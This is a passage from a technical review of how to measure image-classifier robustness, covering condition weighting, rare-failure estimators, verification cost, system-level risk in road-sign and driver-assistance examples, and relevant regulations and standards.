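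The models' ranking held up better than their accuracy levels. Under most shifts, a straight line predicted a model's adversarial accuracy on the new images very well from its accuracy on the old ones. The fit was poorer for noise, fog and contrast, and the outliers were mostly strong models, the kind an operator would consider. When the ranking took into account both shifted images and unforeseen attacks, one CIFAR-10 model fell from 22nd to 57th and another rose from 70th to third.

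### Weights from field data

The most direct remedy for arbitrary weights is to count. An operator can sample recent images from the installed cameras, record how many are foggy, dark or blurred, and use the shares as weights:

expected error = sum over conditions of (share of images × error in that condition)

The shares don't need to be exact. Suppose a model errs on 40% of foggy images and 5% of all others. If fog makes up 10% of images, the expected error is 8.5%. An operator who estimated the share of fog at 5% would have calculated 6.75%. The result is off by the mistake in the share multiplied by the difference between the two error rates, so a rough count is enough when the model does about equally well in both conditions.

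An operator with many labelled images from the field can measure accuracy on those images without simulating anything. Simulation is most useful for conditions too rare to photograph in quantity, but the frequencies of these conditions are also the hardest to estimate. Images collected only in summer, for example, cannot show how often a system will encounter snow. An operational profile, which lists how often a system meets each condition, therefore has to combine counts from field images with outside information such as weather records.

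### More realistic perturbations

Field data can also make the simulated images more realistic. Hasan and Peng (*CrowdCC*, 2026) tested 26 crowd-counting models on 23 corruptions. They kept the contrast and colour saturation of artificial rain, and the brightness and saturation of artificial snow, within ranges they had observed in photographs of real weather.

This takes little effort and seems clearly better than choosing the settings by eye. But it matches only a few statistics of the picture, and raindrops in real footage could differ from simulated ones in ways those statistics miss. Only a test on real images can show whether models rank the same way on them. The benchmark still gives equal weight to all 23 perturbation types and three severities, even though out-of-focus distant crowds raised counting errors by about 99% on average and shadows by under 12%.

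A language model can help decide which conditions to include. In *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a list of available corruptions and a description of each of six uses, such as satellite imaging or factory inspection. GPT-4o selected added clouds for satellite imaging and grid distortion for factory inspection. They ran each request ten times and kept the corruptions selected in a majority of runs.

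CLIP was the most robust of the three models overall, but SigLIP did better in some domains, which supports testing models for a particular use. The formula includes a distribution of perturbations for each domain, but the language model supplies a plausible list of corruptions and settings, not measured frequencies. Agreement between ten runs shows that its choices are stable, but they could still be wrong in the same way every time.

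Developers can also train a generator on examples of a condition, such as snow, to produce perturbations. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) compares this approach with hand-written image changes for training road-sign classifiers, and reports that learned perturbations can reflect real conditions better and improve robustness. The same generator could supply test images, but it would probably be most accurate for the kind of snow in its training examples, so the assessor would still need to know whether those examples are typical. Using one generator for both training and testing would also risk the overfitting seen in the driving experiment.

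### Ranges of weights and separate scores

When the weights remain uncertain, an assessor can state a plausible range and report the worst result within it, as distributionally robust measures do for perturbations. In the earlier example, both networks do worse under motion blur than in fog, so the worst result is at the lowest plausible share of fog. If the share of fog is between 40% and 70%, VGG-19's worst score is 84.0 and ResNet-18's is 83.4, so ResNet-18 does better. If it is between 60% and 90%, the worst scores are 81.0 and 81.6, and VGG-19 does better.

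If the assessor allows every possible weighting, the result is the score in the worst condition. That score may be informative. In the street-scene study, Agnihotri and colleagues found that a model's score under its worst synthetic corruption predicted its performance in real bad weather slightly better than its average score did. But the worst condition may be one the operator never encounters, so the range of weightings should exclude conditions that local knowledge can rule out.

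Reporting each condition separately costs nothing extra, since the assessor has already run the tests, and it lets every operator apply different weights. Sometimes it makes weights unnecessary. ResNet-50 has a lower error than both VGG-19 and ResNet-18 on all 15 types in ImageNet-C, so no reweighting of the types could put either of them ahead. (Reweighting the severities within a type still might.)

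The list of conditions should include more than corruptions of familiar objects. In *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, Spratling (2023) argues that assessors should test the same classifier on clean, corrupted and adversarial images, and on objects from classes it never learned, which it should reject. A method that improves one result can make another worse, and researchers who test only one won't notice. A camera on a public road may encounter unfamiliar objects more often than fog, but neither a perturbation distribution nor a norm ball around images of known classes includes them.

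## What each evaluation costs and how rare a failure it can find

Once an assessor has chosen the conditions to test, the amount of computation available limits how rare a failure the test can find. Computation is conveniently measured in model calls, each of which is one run of the network on one image. Attacks also compute gradients, and *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) counts each gradient as two calls.

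### Counting failures in random draws

If a model fails on a share p of random perturbations, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent draws is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the "rule of three":

no failures in n draws → failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence

A hundred draws without a failure show only that the failure rate for an image is below about 3%. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes 3 million draws without a failure.

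By this rule, PRBench's 100 draws per image are too few to support the 1% tolerance at which it reports ProbAcc, which would take about 300 draws without a failure. An image with a true failure rate of 2% should fail the test, but it has about a 40% chance of showing at most one failure in 100 draws and therefore passing.

Measuring a failure rate takes more draws than putting a limit on it. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, point out that the error has to be judged relative to p, and that the number of draws must then grow in proportion to 1/p:

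relative standard error = √( (1 − p) / (p × n) )

Estimating a failure rate p with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100/p draws. If p is one in a million, that means 100 million draws, of which about 100 would be failures.

Estimating average PR over a whole test set takes much less computation than estimating how rarely the model fails on one image it nearly always gets right, because a few fragile images usually cause most of the failures across the set. With one random draw per image on 10,000 images, an average failure rate of 2% has a standard error of 0.14 percentage points.

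### Multi-level splitting

To estimate very small failure rates, Webb and colleagues adapted a method physicists described in 1951 for particles passing through a barrier. It replaces one rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. It uses their margin, which is negative while the model is right and reaches zero when the model fails.

1. Draw N random perturbations and compute the margin for each.
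2. Keep the tenth with the highest margins. The lowest margin among them becomes the first level.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are N perturbations again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its margin below the level. (This is a Markov chain, in which each step depends only on the current position.) The copies spread out over the region above the level.
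5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares kept.

If L₁, L₂ and so on are the levels, the product is

failure rate = P(margin ≥ L₁) × P(margin ≥ L₂, given margin ≥ L₁) × … × P(margin ≥ 0, given the last level)

Suppose a tenth of the perturbations survive each of five rounds, and in the sixth round 40% have a margin of zero or more. The estimated failure probability is 0.1⁵ × 0.4, or four in a million. At the same survival rate, estimating a one-in-a-million probability takes about six rounds.

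If no perturbation causes a failure, the level never reaches zero and the procedure would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore set a minimum probability, P_min. The algorithm stops and returns zero once the running product drops below P_min, since the product can only fall. In one experiment P_min was e^−250, or about 10^−109.

The next table compares the number of model calls this method needs with the number plain sampling needs. It uses the settings from the paper's first experiment, 10,000 perturbations and 1,000 steps per level, so each level takes 10 million calls.

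| Failure rate | Draws without a failure needed to show the rate is lower | Draws needed to measure it with 10% error | Levels | Calls for splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 | 2 | 20 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million | 4 | 40 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 million | 6 | 60 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion | 100 trillion | 12 | 120 million |

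With these settings, splitting takes more computation than plain sampling for common failures and only slightly less for one-in-a-million failures. It saves more for rarer failures, because each tenfold drop in probability adds only one level. Splitting is about as precise as plain sampling with 100/p draws. If the perturbations were independent, the relative standard error would be 3% for each level and about 7% for six levels together.

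### What Webb's experiments found

Webb and colleagues first tested a small network that takes six numbers describing the paths of two cars and predicts whether they will collide. Exact verification had already settled 500 statements about this network, of which 172 had counterexamples. Splitting found a counterexample for all 172, while plain sampling missed eight, even with 10 billion draws for each. Both methods correctly returned zero for the other 328. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, and plain sampling took about 3 minutes.

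They then estimated failure rates for image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, they used a network with about 2 million parameters (the numbers learned in training). Splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate, while 5 million plain draws took about an hour. At that speed, the 100 million draws needed to estimate a one-in-a-million failure rate would take 20 hours per image. The two methods agreed where plain sampling could produce an estimate.

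GPU memory limited the evaluation of this network to 300 perturbations at a time. With 300, the relative standard error over six levels would be about 40% even under ideal conditions. That is precise enough to distinguish a failure rate of one in a million from one in a thousand, but not from two in a million.

Another experiment tracked a handwritten-digit network as it was trained to be certifiably robust within a radius of 0.1. The certification method ran out of memory at radii of 0.2 and 0.3, and at 0.1 for the first part of training. Splitting worked throughout and showed that robustness at radius 0.3 began to fall after about 20 passes through the training data, which certificates at 0.1 alone would not have shown.

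### When the sampler gets stuck

Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, proved that the estimate approaches the true probability as the number of samples grows, and that choosing the levels during the run is as precise as placing them optimally in advance. In practice the Markov chains take a limited number of steps, and if they move too slowly, the copies stay close together and may never reach the failures.

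In tests by Tit and colleagues, Webb's sampler needed at least 500 steps per level to match a reference estimate on a digit classifier with noise of radius 0.15, while their own method needed 10. On an ImageNet photograph classified by a ResNet-18, Webb's sampler returned a failure rate of zero even with many samples and steps, although methods that use gradients found a positive rate. An operator who saw only the zero could not have known that the sampler was stuck.

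The method weights each perturbation by e^(−β × shortfall), where the shortfall is how far the margin is below zero, instead of discarding every perturbation below a level. It gradually raises β from zero until almost all the weight is on failures. It also uses the gradient to choose which way to move the perturbations, so they reach failures sooner. In a test on an artificial linear problem with a known answer, the gradient helped only a little at a failure rate of one in a million, but a great deal at one in a trillion.

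Tit and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many runs. A single run can still be far off. If nine runs in ten returned zero and the tenth returned ten times the true rate, the average would be right, but most assessors who ran the test once would get zero. Tit and colleagues note that estimates of rare events tend to come out too low. Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) give the same warning about tests of autonomous vehicles and add that such underestimates are extremely hard to detect.

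### Testing a threshold instead of measuring a rate

Often an assessor needs to know only whether the failure rate is below some limit. In *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) designed a test for this, called Last Particle, that needs much less computation. It keeps a few perturbations, often just two. In each round it replaces the one with the lowest margin with a copy of another, then moves the copy a few dozen random steps. The image fails the test if every margin rises above zero within m rounds, and passes otherwise.

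With two perturbations, each round reduces the remaining probability by a factor of about 1.65 on average, so reaching 10^−10 takes about 46 rounds. Tit and colleagues set the maximum number of rounds, m, at 64 to keep the chance of a false pass at or below 1%. At 40 steps per round, 64 rounds take 2,560 calls. Plain sampling would need about 46 billion draws without a failure to give the same assurance.

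Testing a ResNet-50 on 100 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, with a limit of 10^−15, took an average of 1,160 to 1,537 calls per photograph, or 26 to 34 seconds, depending on the noise radius. The share of photographs that passed fell from 81% at radius 0.02 to 59% at radius 0.06. At 34 seconds each, 10,000 photographs would take about four days on one graphics card.

The 1% guarantee assumes that the random steps produce independent perturbations, which is true only as the number of steps approaches infinity. This assumption seemed to matter when Last Particle was compared with an exact verifier on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, using a limit of 10^−50. The verifier found that the required property failed in 112 cases. Last Particle wrongly passed nine of them, and it made the same decisions in all ten runs.

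Tit and colleagues attribute the nine errors to a limit that was too high, but this is hard to accept for most of the errors. A cube that fills 10^−50 of a five-dimensional space spans only 10^−10 of the range in each dimension, which is finer than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent. It seems more likely that the sampler got stuck, or that some failures lie exactly on the edge of the allowed region.

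### Other estimators

Importance sampling draws perturbations from a distribution that produces more failures, then gives those failures less weight to correct for oversampling them. If the new distribution rarely reaches a second cluster of failures, most runs miss that cluster, and an occasional failure found there gets an enormous weight.

Bai and colleagues avoid this by finding the most probable failure in every such cluster before they start sampling. They prove that the method stays efficient as failures become rarer if the noise is Gaussian and the network is piecewise linear. But finding those points requires solving a series of optimisation problems much like those in exact verification, so the guarantee is impractical for large networks. *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses an attack to find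 the failures instead. This is quicker, but it depends on the attack succeeding, and Tit and Furon say that it can't handle inputs as large as ImageNet pictures.

Several of the methods that Zhao surveys use concentration inequalities, which limit how far an average of random draws can stray from its true value. The best known is Hoeffding's:

draws needed = ln(2/α) / (2t²)

Here t is the permitted error in the failure rate and α is the chance of exceeding it. For an error of one percentage point with 95% confidence, the assessor needs about 18,400 draws. That number is enough for any network and any distribution the assessor can sample from, and the method uses no Markov chain that could get stuck. The method is of little use for rare failures, because limiting the error to one in a million would take almost 2 trillion draws.

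PROVEN, one of the surveyed methods, needs no sampling. It encloses the network's output between two linear functions and applies Hoeffding's inequality to them. This gives a guaranteed upper limit on the failure rate, but the limit will be far too pessimistic if the linear functions fit the output poorly.

### Why exact verification is hard

An exact verifier has to determine whether any perturbation in the set causes an error. Most image networks contain ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the sign of every ReLU's input were fixed, the network would be linear and the question would be easy. But each ReLU whose input can change sign across the set doubles the number of cases, so 50 of them give about 10^15 cases.

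Verifiers can rule out many cases at once, but no known algorithm is fast on every network. Verification is NP-hard, so an algorithm that was always fast could also be used to quickly solve a large family of difficult problems, such as 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses like "a or b or not c".

A ReLU network can express such a list. With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 if the example clause is false and 0 if it is true. For an input x between 0 and 1, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. If the network outputs the sum of these terms over every clause and every input, the output can reach zero only if some choice satisfies the whole list. A verifier that could quickly tell whether the output reaches zero would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

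Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a benchmark built from networks of this kind, with known answers. Other benchmarks in the competition show the size of network that verifiers now attempt:

| Network | Parameters | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | CIFAR-10, radius 1/255 |
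| ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million | CIFAR-100 |
| ResNet | 3.6 million | TinyImageNet, 64-by-64-pixel pictures |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | ImageNet, from one altered pixel to all of them |

The benchmarks' proposers, some of them from competing teams, chose these sizes. Verifiers don't necessarily solve every case, and they had 100 seconds per image for the transformers and ResNets. The CIFAR-100 ResNets were easier to verify than ordinary networks of their size because their developers had used a verification method during training. The transformers had only two or three layers and about 60% clean accuracy. ViT-L, the large transformer in PRBench, has about 300 million parameters, roughly 4,000 times as many as these transformers.

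Exact verification of a photograph classifier at small radii is therefore realistic for networks of a few million parameters trained with verification in mind. An operator installing a large pretrained model will usually have to rely on attacks, sampling or randomised smoothing.

### The cost of an attack

PGD with 20 steps from each of three starting points computes 60 gradients, which takes about 120 calls. Standard AutoAttack needs far more calls for an image on which all its attacks fail. The first attack takes 100 gradient steps. The second version of PGD and FAB each take 100 steps towards each of nine wrong labels, and Square Attack tries up to 5,000 changes. The total is 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 further calls, or roughly 9,000 calls. If the first attack succeeds, the image needs only about 200 calls.

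Attackers and evaluators can use much more compute. The transformer benchmark excludes images that PGD could break with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, so that only difficult ones remain. That search takes up to 200,000 calls per image.

| Test of one image | Approximate calls | What the assessor needs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random draws | 100 | Predicted labels | Misses failure rates below about 3% |
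| Random draws for a one-in-a-million rate | 100 million | Predicted labels | Misses much rarer failures |
| Splitting for a one-in-a-million rate | 60 million | Scores for every label | Estimate too low if the sampler gets stuck |
| Last Particle, limit 10^−15 | 1,000–1,500 | Scores for every label | Passes an image it should fail |
| PGD, three starts | 120 | Gradients | Misses an existing failure |
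| AutoAttack | Up to 9,000 | Gradients and scores | Misses an existing failure |
| Randomised smoothing | 100,000 | Predicted labels | Certified radius too small |
| Exact verification | Often limited to 100 seconds | The full network | No answer in time |

Whether random tests take less compute than worst-case tests depends on how rare a failure matters. A hundred random draws take slightly less compute than a short PGD attack, but measuring a one-in-a-million failure rate on a single image by plain sampling takes more than running AutoAttack on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

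Access to the model can limit the choice of method before cost does. A company that buys a model through an online service may see only its labels, so it can't use PGD or splitting but can still use plain sampling. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, also treat the network as a closed box. They add Gaussian noise to a whole test set many times and report the error that 95% of the runs stay below. This is simple to compute, but it requires the probabilities the model gives to each label, and it can't show how rarely a single image fails.

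### How each test can give false assurance

When sampling or an attack finds a misclassified perturbation, the failure is certain because anyone can confirm it by running the model on that perturbation. A clean result can be wrong, however. Webb's experiment with 10 billion draws shows that plain sampling can miss a failure, and the ResNet-18 result shows that a more sophisticated sampler can too.

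Attacks miss failures that are hard to reach by following the gradient. Every case in the competition's SoundnessBench has a known counterexample, and the benchmark's developers deliberately hid some of these from attacks such as PGD. An assessor who used only PGD on those cases would wrongly conclude that the network was robust. The benchmark is mainly meant to catch faulty verifiers, since any verifier that reports one of these cases as safe must contain a bug. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one.

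A correct certificate guarantees robustness to the perturbations it covers, but it may be too loose to be useful. Tit and colleagues compared Last Particle with DeepPoly, a fast certification method, on four digit networks. At radius 0.015, DeepPoly certified 82% of images and Last Particle passed 99%. At radius 0.06, the figures were 28% and 93%. The true share of robust images probably lies between the two figures, but at the larger radius they are 65 points apart, which is too wide a range for choosing a model.

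An assessor can use an attack to check a sampler's estimate of the failure rate. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with σ = 0.1 and the attack finds an error at a distance of 0.5. If the decision boundary is roughly flat, the failure rate should be about three in ten million. If the sampler's estimate is below 10^−15, either the error is an unusually thin spike or the sampler is stuck. Running the sampler again with more steps, or starting some of its perturbations near the error the attack found, would help to tell which.

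## Which measures reflect risk in deployment

Even an accurate failure rate is only part of what an operator needs to know. Risk also depends on how often each condition occurs and on how much damage a failure does:

risk = sum over conditions of (frequency of the condition × chance of failure in it × harm per failure)

Average PR estimates the middle factor for small perturbations. It reflects frequency only to the extent that the assessor's perturbation distribution matches the perturbations in the camera's images. One minus adversarial accuracy estimates the chance of failure once a capable attacker has tampered with an image, so the operator still has to find out how often such tampering happens. CVaR averages the model's loss, which doesn't depend on how much harm a mistake causes.

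None of these scores measures how much harm an error causes. Misreading a 30 mph limit as 80 mph lowers a classifier's accuracy by the same amount as misreading it as 20. An assessor can account for some of this difference by counting only the errors that matter. Zhao recommends defining an adversarial example as an input that would make the whole system fail, and taking the perturbation radius from the system's specification.

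### From one image to a whole system

Zhao describes three levels of claim. The first is probabilistic robustness (PR) around a single image. The second is the average PR over the inputs a system meets, weighted by its operational profile. The third is the system's failure rate, per demand or per hour. Zhao points out that safety is a property of the whole system, and that a model's score doesn't reflect redundancy, fail-safes or human oversight. Estimating system failures by multiplying the model's error rate by the number of images can therefore be wrong by orders of magnitude.

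Suppose a car reads each road sign from five video frames and takes the majority label, and the model misreads 1% of frames. If the errors are independent, at least three of the five frames are wrong in about one approach in 100,000. If every error has a cause that affects all five frames, such as low sun, voting doesn't help and the failure rate is 1%. The true rate is probably in between. If a tenth of the errors have such a shared cause, the system fails on about one approach in 1,000, which is 100 times as often as the independent calculation suggests. Evaluators can easily assume independence when using PR, because a benchmark draws fresh noise for every copy of an image, whereas fog lasts for the whole approach.

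Adding a second sensor can reduce or increase the share of obstacles a car misses, depending on how the car combines the two. If a camera and a radar each miss 10% of obstacles independently, a car that brakes when either detects something misses 1%, while a car that brakes only when both do misses 19%. Manufacturers may still prefer the second rule because it causes fewer false alarms, and unnecessary braking on a motorway is also dangerous.

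In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined two crashes from early 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-E cars in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph at night. Three people died, and neither car recorded any braking by the driver or the system before impact. Ford's emergency braking combines camera and radar data and acts only when it has high confidence in a hazard. Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect current systems of this type to reach that confidence for a stationary vehicle in such conditions.

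Above 65 mph, the cars' cruise control doesn't slow for stationary vehicles, so even a perfect vision model would not have made it brake. Ford designed it this way because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars.

The drivers were the last safeguard, but the NTSB found that one was distracted by the car's screen and the other was impaired and probably using a phone. Ford's monitoring system warned drivers only after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, so a brief glance at the road reset the timer. The NTSB attributes both drivers' inattention partly to overreliance on the automation. If people watch the road less when a system usually works, an assessor can't treat their mistakes as independent of the system's.

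In other deployments, a person reviews the images on which the model has low confidence, but a change in image conditions can produce more of these than the reviewers can handle. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 44 classifiers on photographs of ImageNet pictures displayed on a screen or printed. With a confidence threshold chosen to accept 80% of clean images, the classifiers accepted 53% of the screen photographs and 19% of the print photographs, averaged over all capture conditions. An operator who had hired enough reviewers for 20% of the images would have had to review 47% of the screen photographs or 81% of the print photographs.

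About 10% of the screen photographs kept the right label but fell below the threshold. PR and adversarial accuracy would count those as successes, although the operator has to pay someone to look at them. Among the images that passed the check, about 10% of the screen photographs and 19% of the prints had the wrong label.

### A road-sign example

Suppose a company's cars use cameras to recognise stop signs. A miss occurs when the system hasn't recognised a stop sign by the time the car reaches it. In this example, the average harm per miss is low because most drivers see the sign themselves.

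| Condition | Encounters | Chance of a miss | Misses | Average harm per miss | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 800,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 8 | $500 | $4,000 |
| Night or rain | 170,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 17 | $1,000 | $17,000 |
| Fog or glare | 30,000 | 1 in 500 | 60 | $2,000 | $120,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 85 | | $141,000 |

The system misses 85 stop signs in a million, so a car that passes 20 an hour would miss one about every 590 hours. Fog and glare account for 3% of encounters but 85% of the expected harm, so a company that tested only in daylight would overlook most of the risk.

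The fog figure is also likely to be the least certain, and Zhao stresses that any claim about the system has to reflect such uncertainty. If the rate of 1 in 500 comes from four misses in 2,000 test approaches, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.5%. The total expected harm could then range from about $54,000 to $330,000.

Now add people who tamper with signs. Suppose an altered sign defeats the system half of the time, and a miss costs $5,000 on average because attackers choose busy junctions. Each encounter with an altered sign then adds $2,500:

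attack term = altered signs per million encounters × 0.5 × $5,000

Records of malicious incidents are too patchy to show how often attacks occur. Attacks make up less than 2% of the total risk if one encounter in a million involves an altered sign, and about 95% if 1,000 in a million do. The risk from attacks equals the ordinary risk at about 56 altered signs per million encounters.

The company may be able to choose a model without a precise estimate of how many signs are altered. Suppose a second model misses altered signs 20% of the time, but misses ordinary signs 50% more often than the first model in every condition. Per million encounters, it adds $70,500 of harm from missed ordinary signs and saves $1,500 for each altered sign, so it is the better choice if more than 47 signs are altered. A company that is confident the number is below ten should keep the first model, and one that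 expects hundreds should switch. If the plausible range includes 47, learning more about tampering is probably more useful than another robustness test.

The 50% in this example is the success rate of a physical sign against the whole system, not a result for tiny pixel changes. The attack term is less stable than the others because people copy attacks that work, whereas fog doesn't become more common when a camera handles it badly. One successful method could affect thousands of cars with the same software in one day. Expected harm is the same whether a given number of crashes happen in one day or over years, though a company might reasonably fear the first case more.

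### What goes wrong on the road without an attacker

In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras to see the road. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA reports nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions, such as glare, that were impairing its cameras, or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

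NHTSA moved the investigation to a more detailed stage, which covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to S&P Global's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*. It has not concluded that the cars have a defect.

The investigation is about whether the system detects when its visibility is poor, which none of the robustness scores measures. Two models with the same accuracy in fog pose different risks if one warns the driver several seconds earlier. For each condition, an assessor could record the share of failures that followed a timely warning.

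A widespread fault can carry little risk. In July 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation into unexpected braking that covered 695,000 Teslas, citing the low demonstrated hazard, as Reuters reported in *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). A score that counts errors without weighing their harm can't distinguish this kind of fault from a failure to see the car ahead.

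Calculating a failure rate requires the distance driven as well as the number of crashes, so the nine crashes alone aren't enough. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode and for the distance at which the system can detect objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare. These figures would supply much of what the risk formula needs.

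But the mileage request doesn't separate good visibility from bad. If FSD had covered a billion miles, nine crashes would be a rate of nine per billion. If only 1% of those miles had poor visibility, the rate in poor visibility would be 900 per billion. The crash count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the NTSB considers national data on crashes with such systems probably incomplete.

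These cases show that failures can kill people even without an attacker, which is a good reason to test models in the conditions where they will be used. PR measured within a small norm ball does not cover glare or dust.

### Why road miles are not enough

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) examines how many miles an autonomous vehicle would have to drive to demonstrate its reliability. Human drivers in the US cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its automated cars do no worse. A test fleet of 100 cars, each covering 1,000 miles a day, would take about eight years to drive that far. Each new version of the software also weakens the evidence from earlier miles, because the new model may fail in different situations.

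A company with a large fleet can drive the required distance quickly. Two million cars that each drive ten miles a day with the system switched on would cover 300 million miles in 15 days. But the public bears the risk while those miles are driven. Rare conditions take much longer to test. If 1% of miles are foggy, the company needs 30 billion miles in total to show the same rate in fog.

The mileage argument therefore supports searching for failures before release, whether by simulating rare conditions or by running attacks. It doesn't favour one method over the other, and either is useful only if its results predict how the model performs on real images.

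### Do test scores predict real failures?

Wei and colleagues tried to predict which individual pictures a classifier would get wrong after someone displayed or printed them and photographed them again, using only pictures it had originally labelled correctly. For each picture, they made 18 corrupted copies on a computer, using nine types of corruption at two severities. They averaged the probability the classifier assigned to the true label across these copies, and treated pictures with a low average as risky.

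The next table shows the share of failures that an assessor would find by testing only the riskiest 20% of pictures. It covers mild capture conditions, in which the classifiers still averaged at least 40% accuracy.

| How the assessor ranks the pictures | Screen photographs | Printed photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 18 corrupted copies | 67% | 45% |
| Average over 18 geometric and brightness changes | 60% | 37% |
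| Confidence on the clean picture | 58% | 36% |
| Random order (expected) | 20% | 20% |

The first ranking found about nine percentage points more of the failures than clean confidence did. It needs 18 extra model calls per picture, which is less work than photographing a print under many settings. The ranking depends on each picture having its own score. When Wei and colleagues gave a picture the score of another from the same class, the ranking was only slightly better than chance. In the harshest print conditions, even the correct scores ranked failures almost at random.

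This is fairly direct evidence that a distributional score can predict real failures. Wei and colleagues also ranked pictures by the share of corrupted copies the classifier labelled correctly, a rough estimate of each picture's PR under those corruptions. This ranking did somewhat worse than the one based on average probability, though it did better on prints when the budget was only 10% of pictures. None of the rankings in their main comparison was based on an attack, so the study can't show whether a worst-case score would have done as well.

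Predicting a whole model's accuracy is harder. Wei and colleagues used clean and synthetic results to predict each classifier's accuracy under mild real conditions, with an average error of 2.9 percentage points for screen photographs and 3.4 for prints. Adding statistics that link each clean picture to its corrupted copy reduced the error for prints to 2.3 points but slightly increased it for screens. Errors of this size are often larger than the gap between two models on an operator's shortlist, so the operator should compare the final candidates on real images, as with simulated weather.

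### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, for example through redundancy and backup plans. They must also resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses, with measures against adversarial examples where appropriate.

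The article sets no radius, tolerance or pass mark. But it deals with ordinary faults and attacks separately, so a provider can't satisfy both requirements with either PR or adversarial accuracy alone. A provider could cite the words "where appropriate" to argue that nobody can attack a closed factory line. That argument has to be based on who can reach the system, and a high PR doesn't support it.

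The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, providers of stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics have until 2 December 2027 to comply, instead of 2 August 2026, and providers of systems inside regulated products have until 2 August 2028. Work on the European standards continues, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

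The amending law also narrows the term "safety component", which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. The term now covers only AI intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, so it would exclude a camera that checks phone cases for scratches. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to the stop-sign system in the example, because the Act leaves AI requirements for cars to vehicle legislation.

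International standards also cover parts of the problem. Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029, on the robustness of neural networks, describes statistical, formal and empirical methods of assessment, and part 2 covers formal methods. ISO 21448 covers harm caused by road vehicles when nothing has broken, for example because a camera works poorly in low sun. It excludes cyberattacks, which other standards cover. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles.

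Nothing in the scope of these standards implies that one kind of test can replace the other. A carmaker could presumably meet ISO 21448 without testing any attacks, but only because a security standard would require it to deal with them.

### A minimum set of scores

Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, treat robustness to distribution shift, noisy inputs and attacks as joint requirements for vision models. Requiring all three is a sensible default when an operator knows little about the deployment, but robustness to attacks is unnecessary if outsiders can't reach the inputs.

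Every operator needs to know how often the system fails in the conditions it will meet. An operator also needs an attack test if someone could gain from an error and can alter what the camera sees or the file it produces. If other sensors, several frames or a person's judgement affect the outcome, the operator needs to test the whole system. The table applies these rules to common deployments. Its entries are judgements, and an operator who knows more about a particular system should adjust them.

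| Deployment | Ordinary conditions | Attacks | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting personal photographs | Accuracy on typical users' pictures | None | None |
| Inspection in a closed factory | Missed defects and false rejections by lighting and camera, with a rare-failure estimate for dangerous defects | None, unless a supplier could disguise faults | Share of images that staff must review |
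| Medical imaging | Missed findings and false alarms by scanner and hospital, PR under measured scanner noise | Altered files, if anyone with a motive can reach them | Errors that remain after a doctor's review |
| Driver assistance | Misses and false alarms per approach by visibility, including the worst plausible condition | Signs and stickers that work from many views | Timely warnings, crashes per mile by condition |
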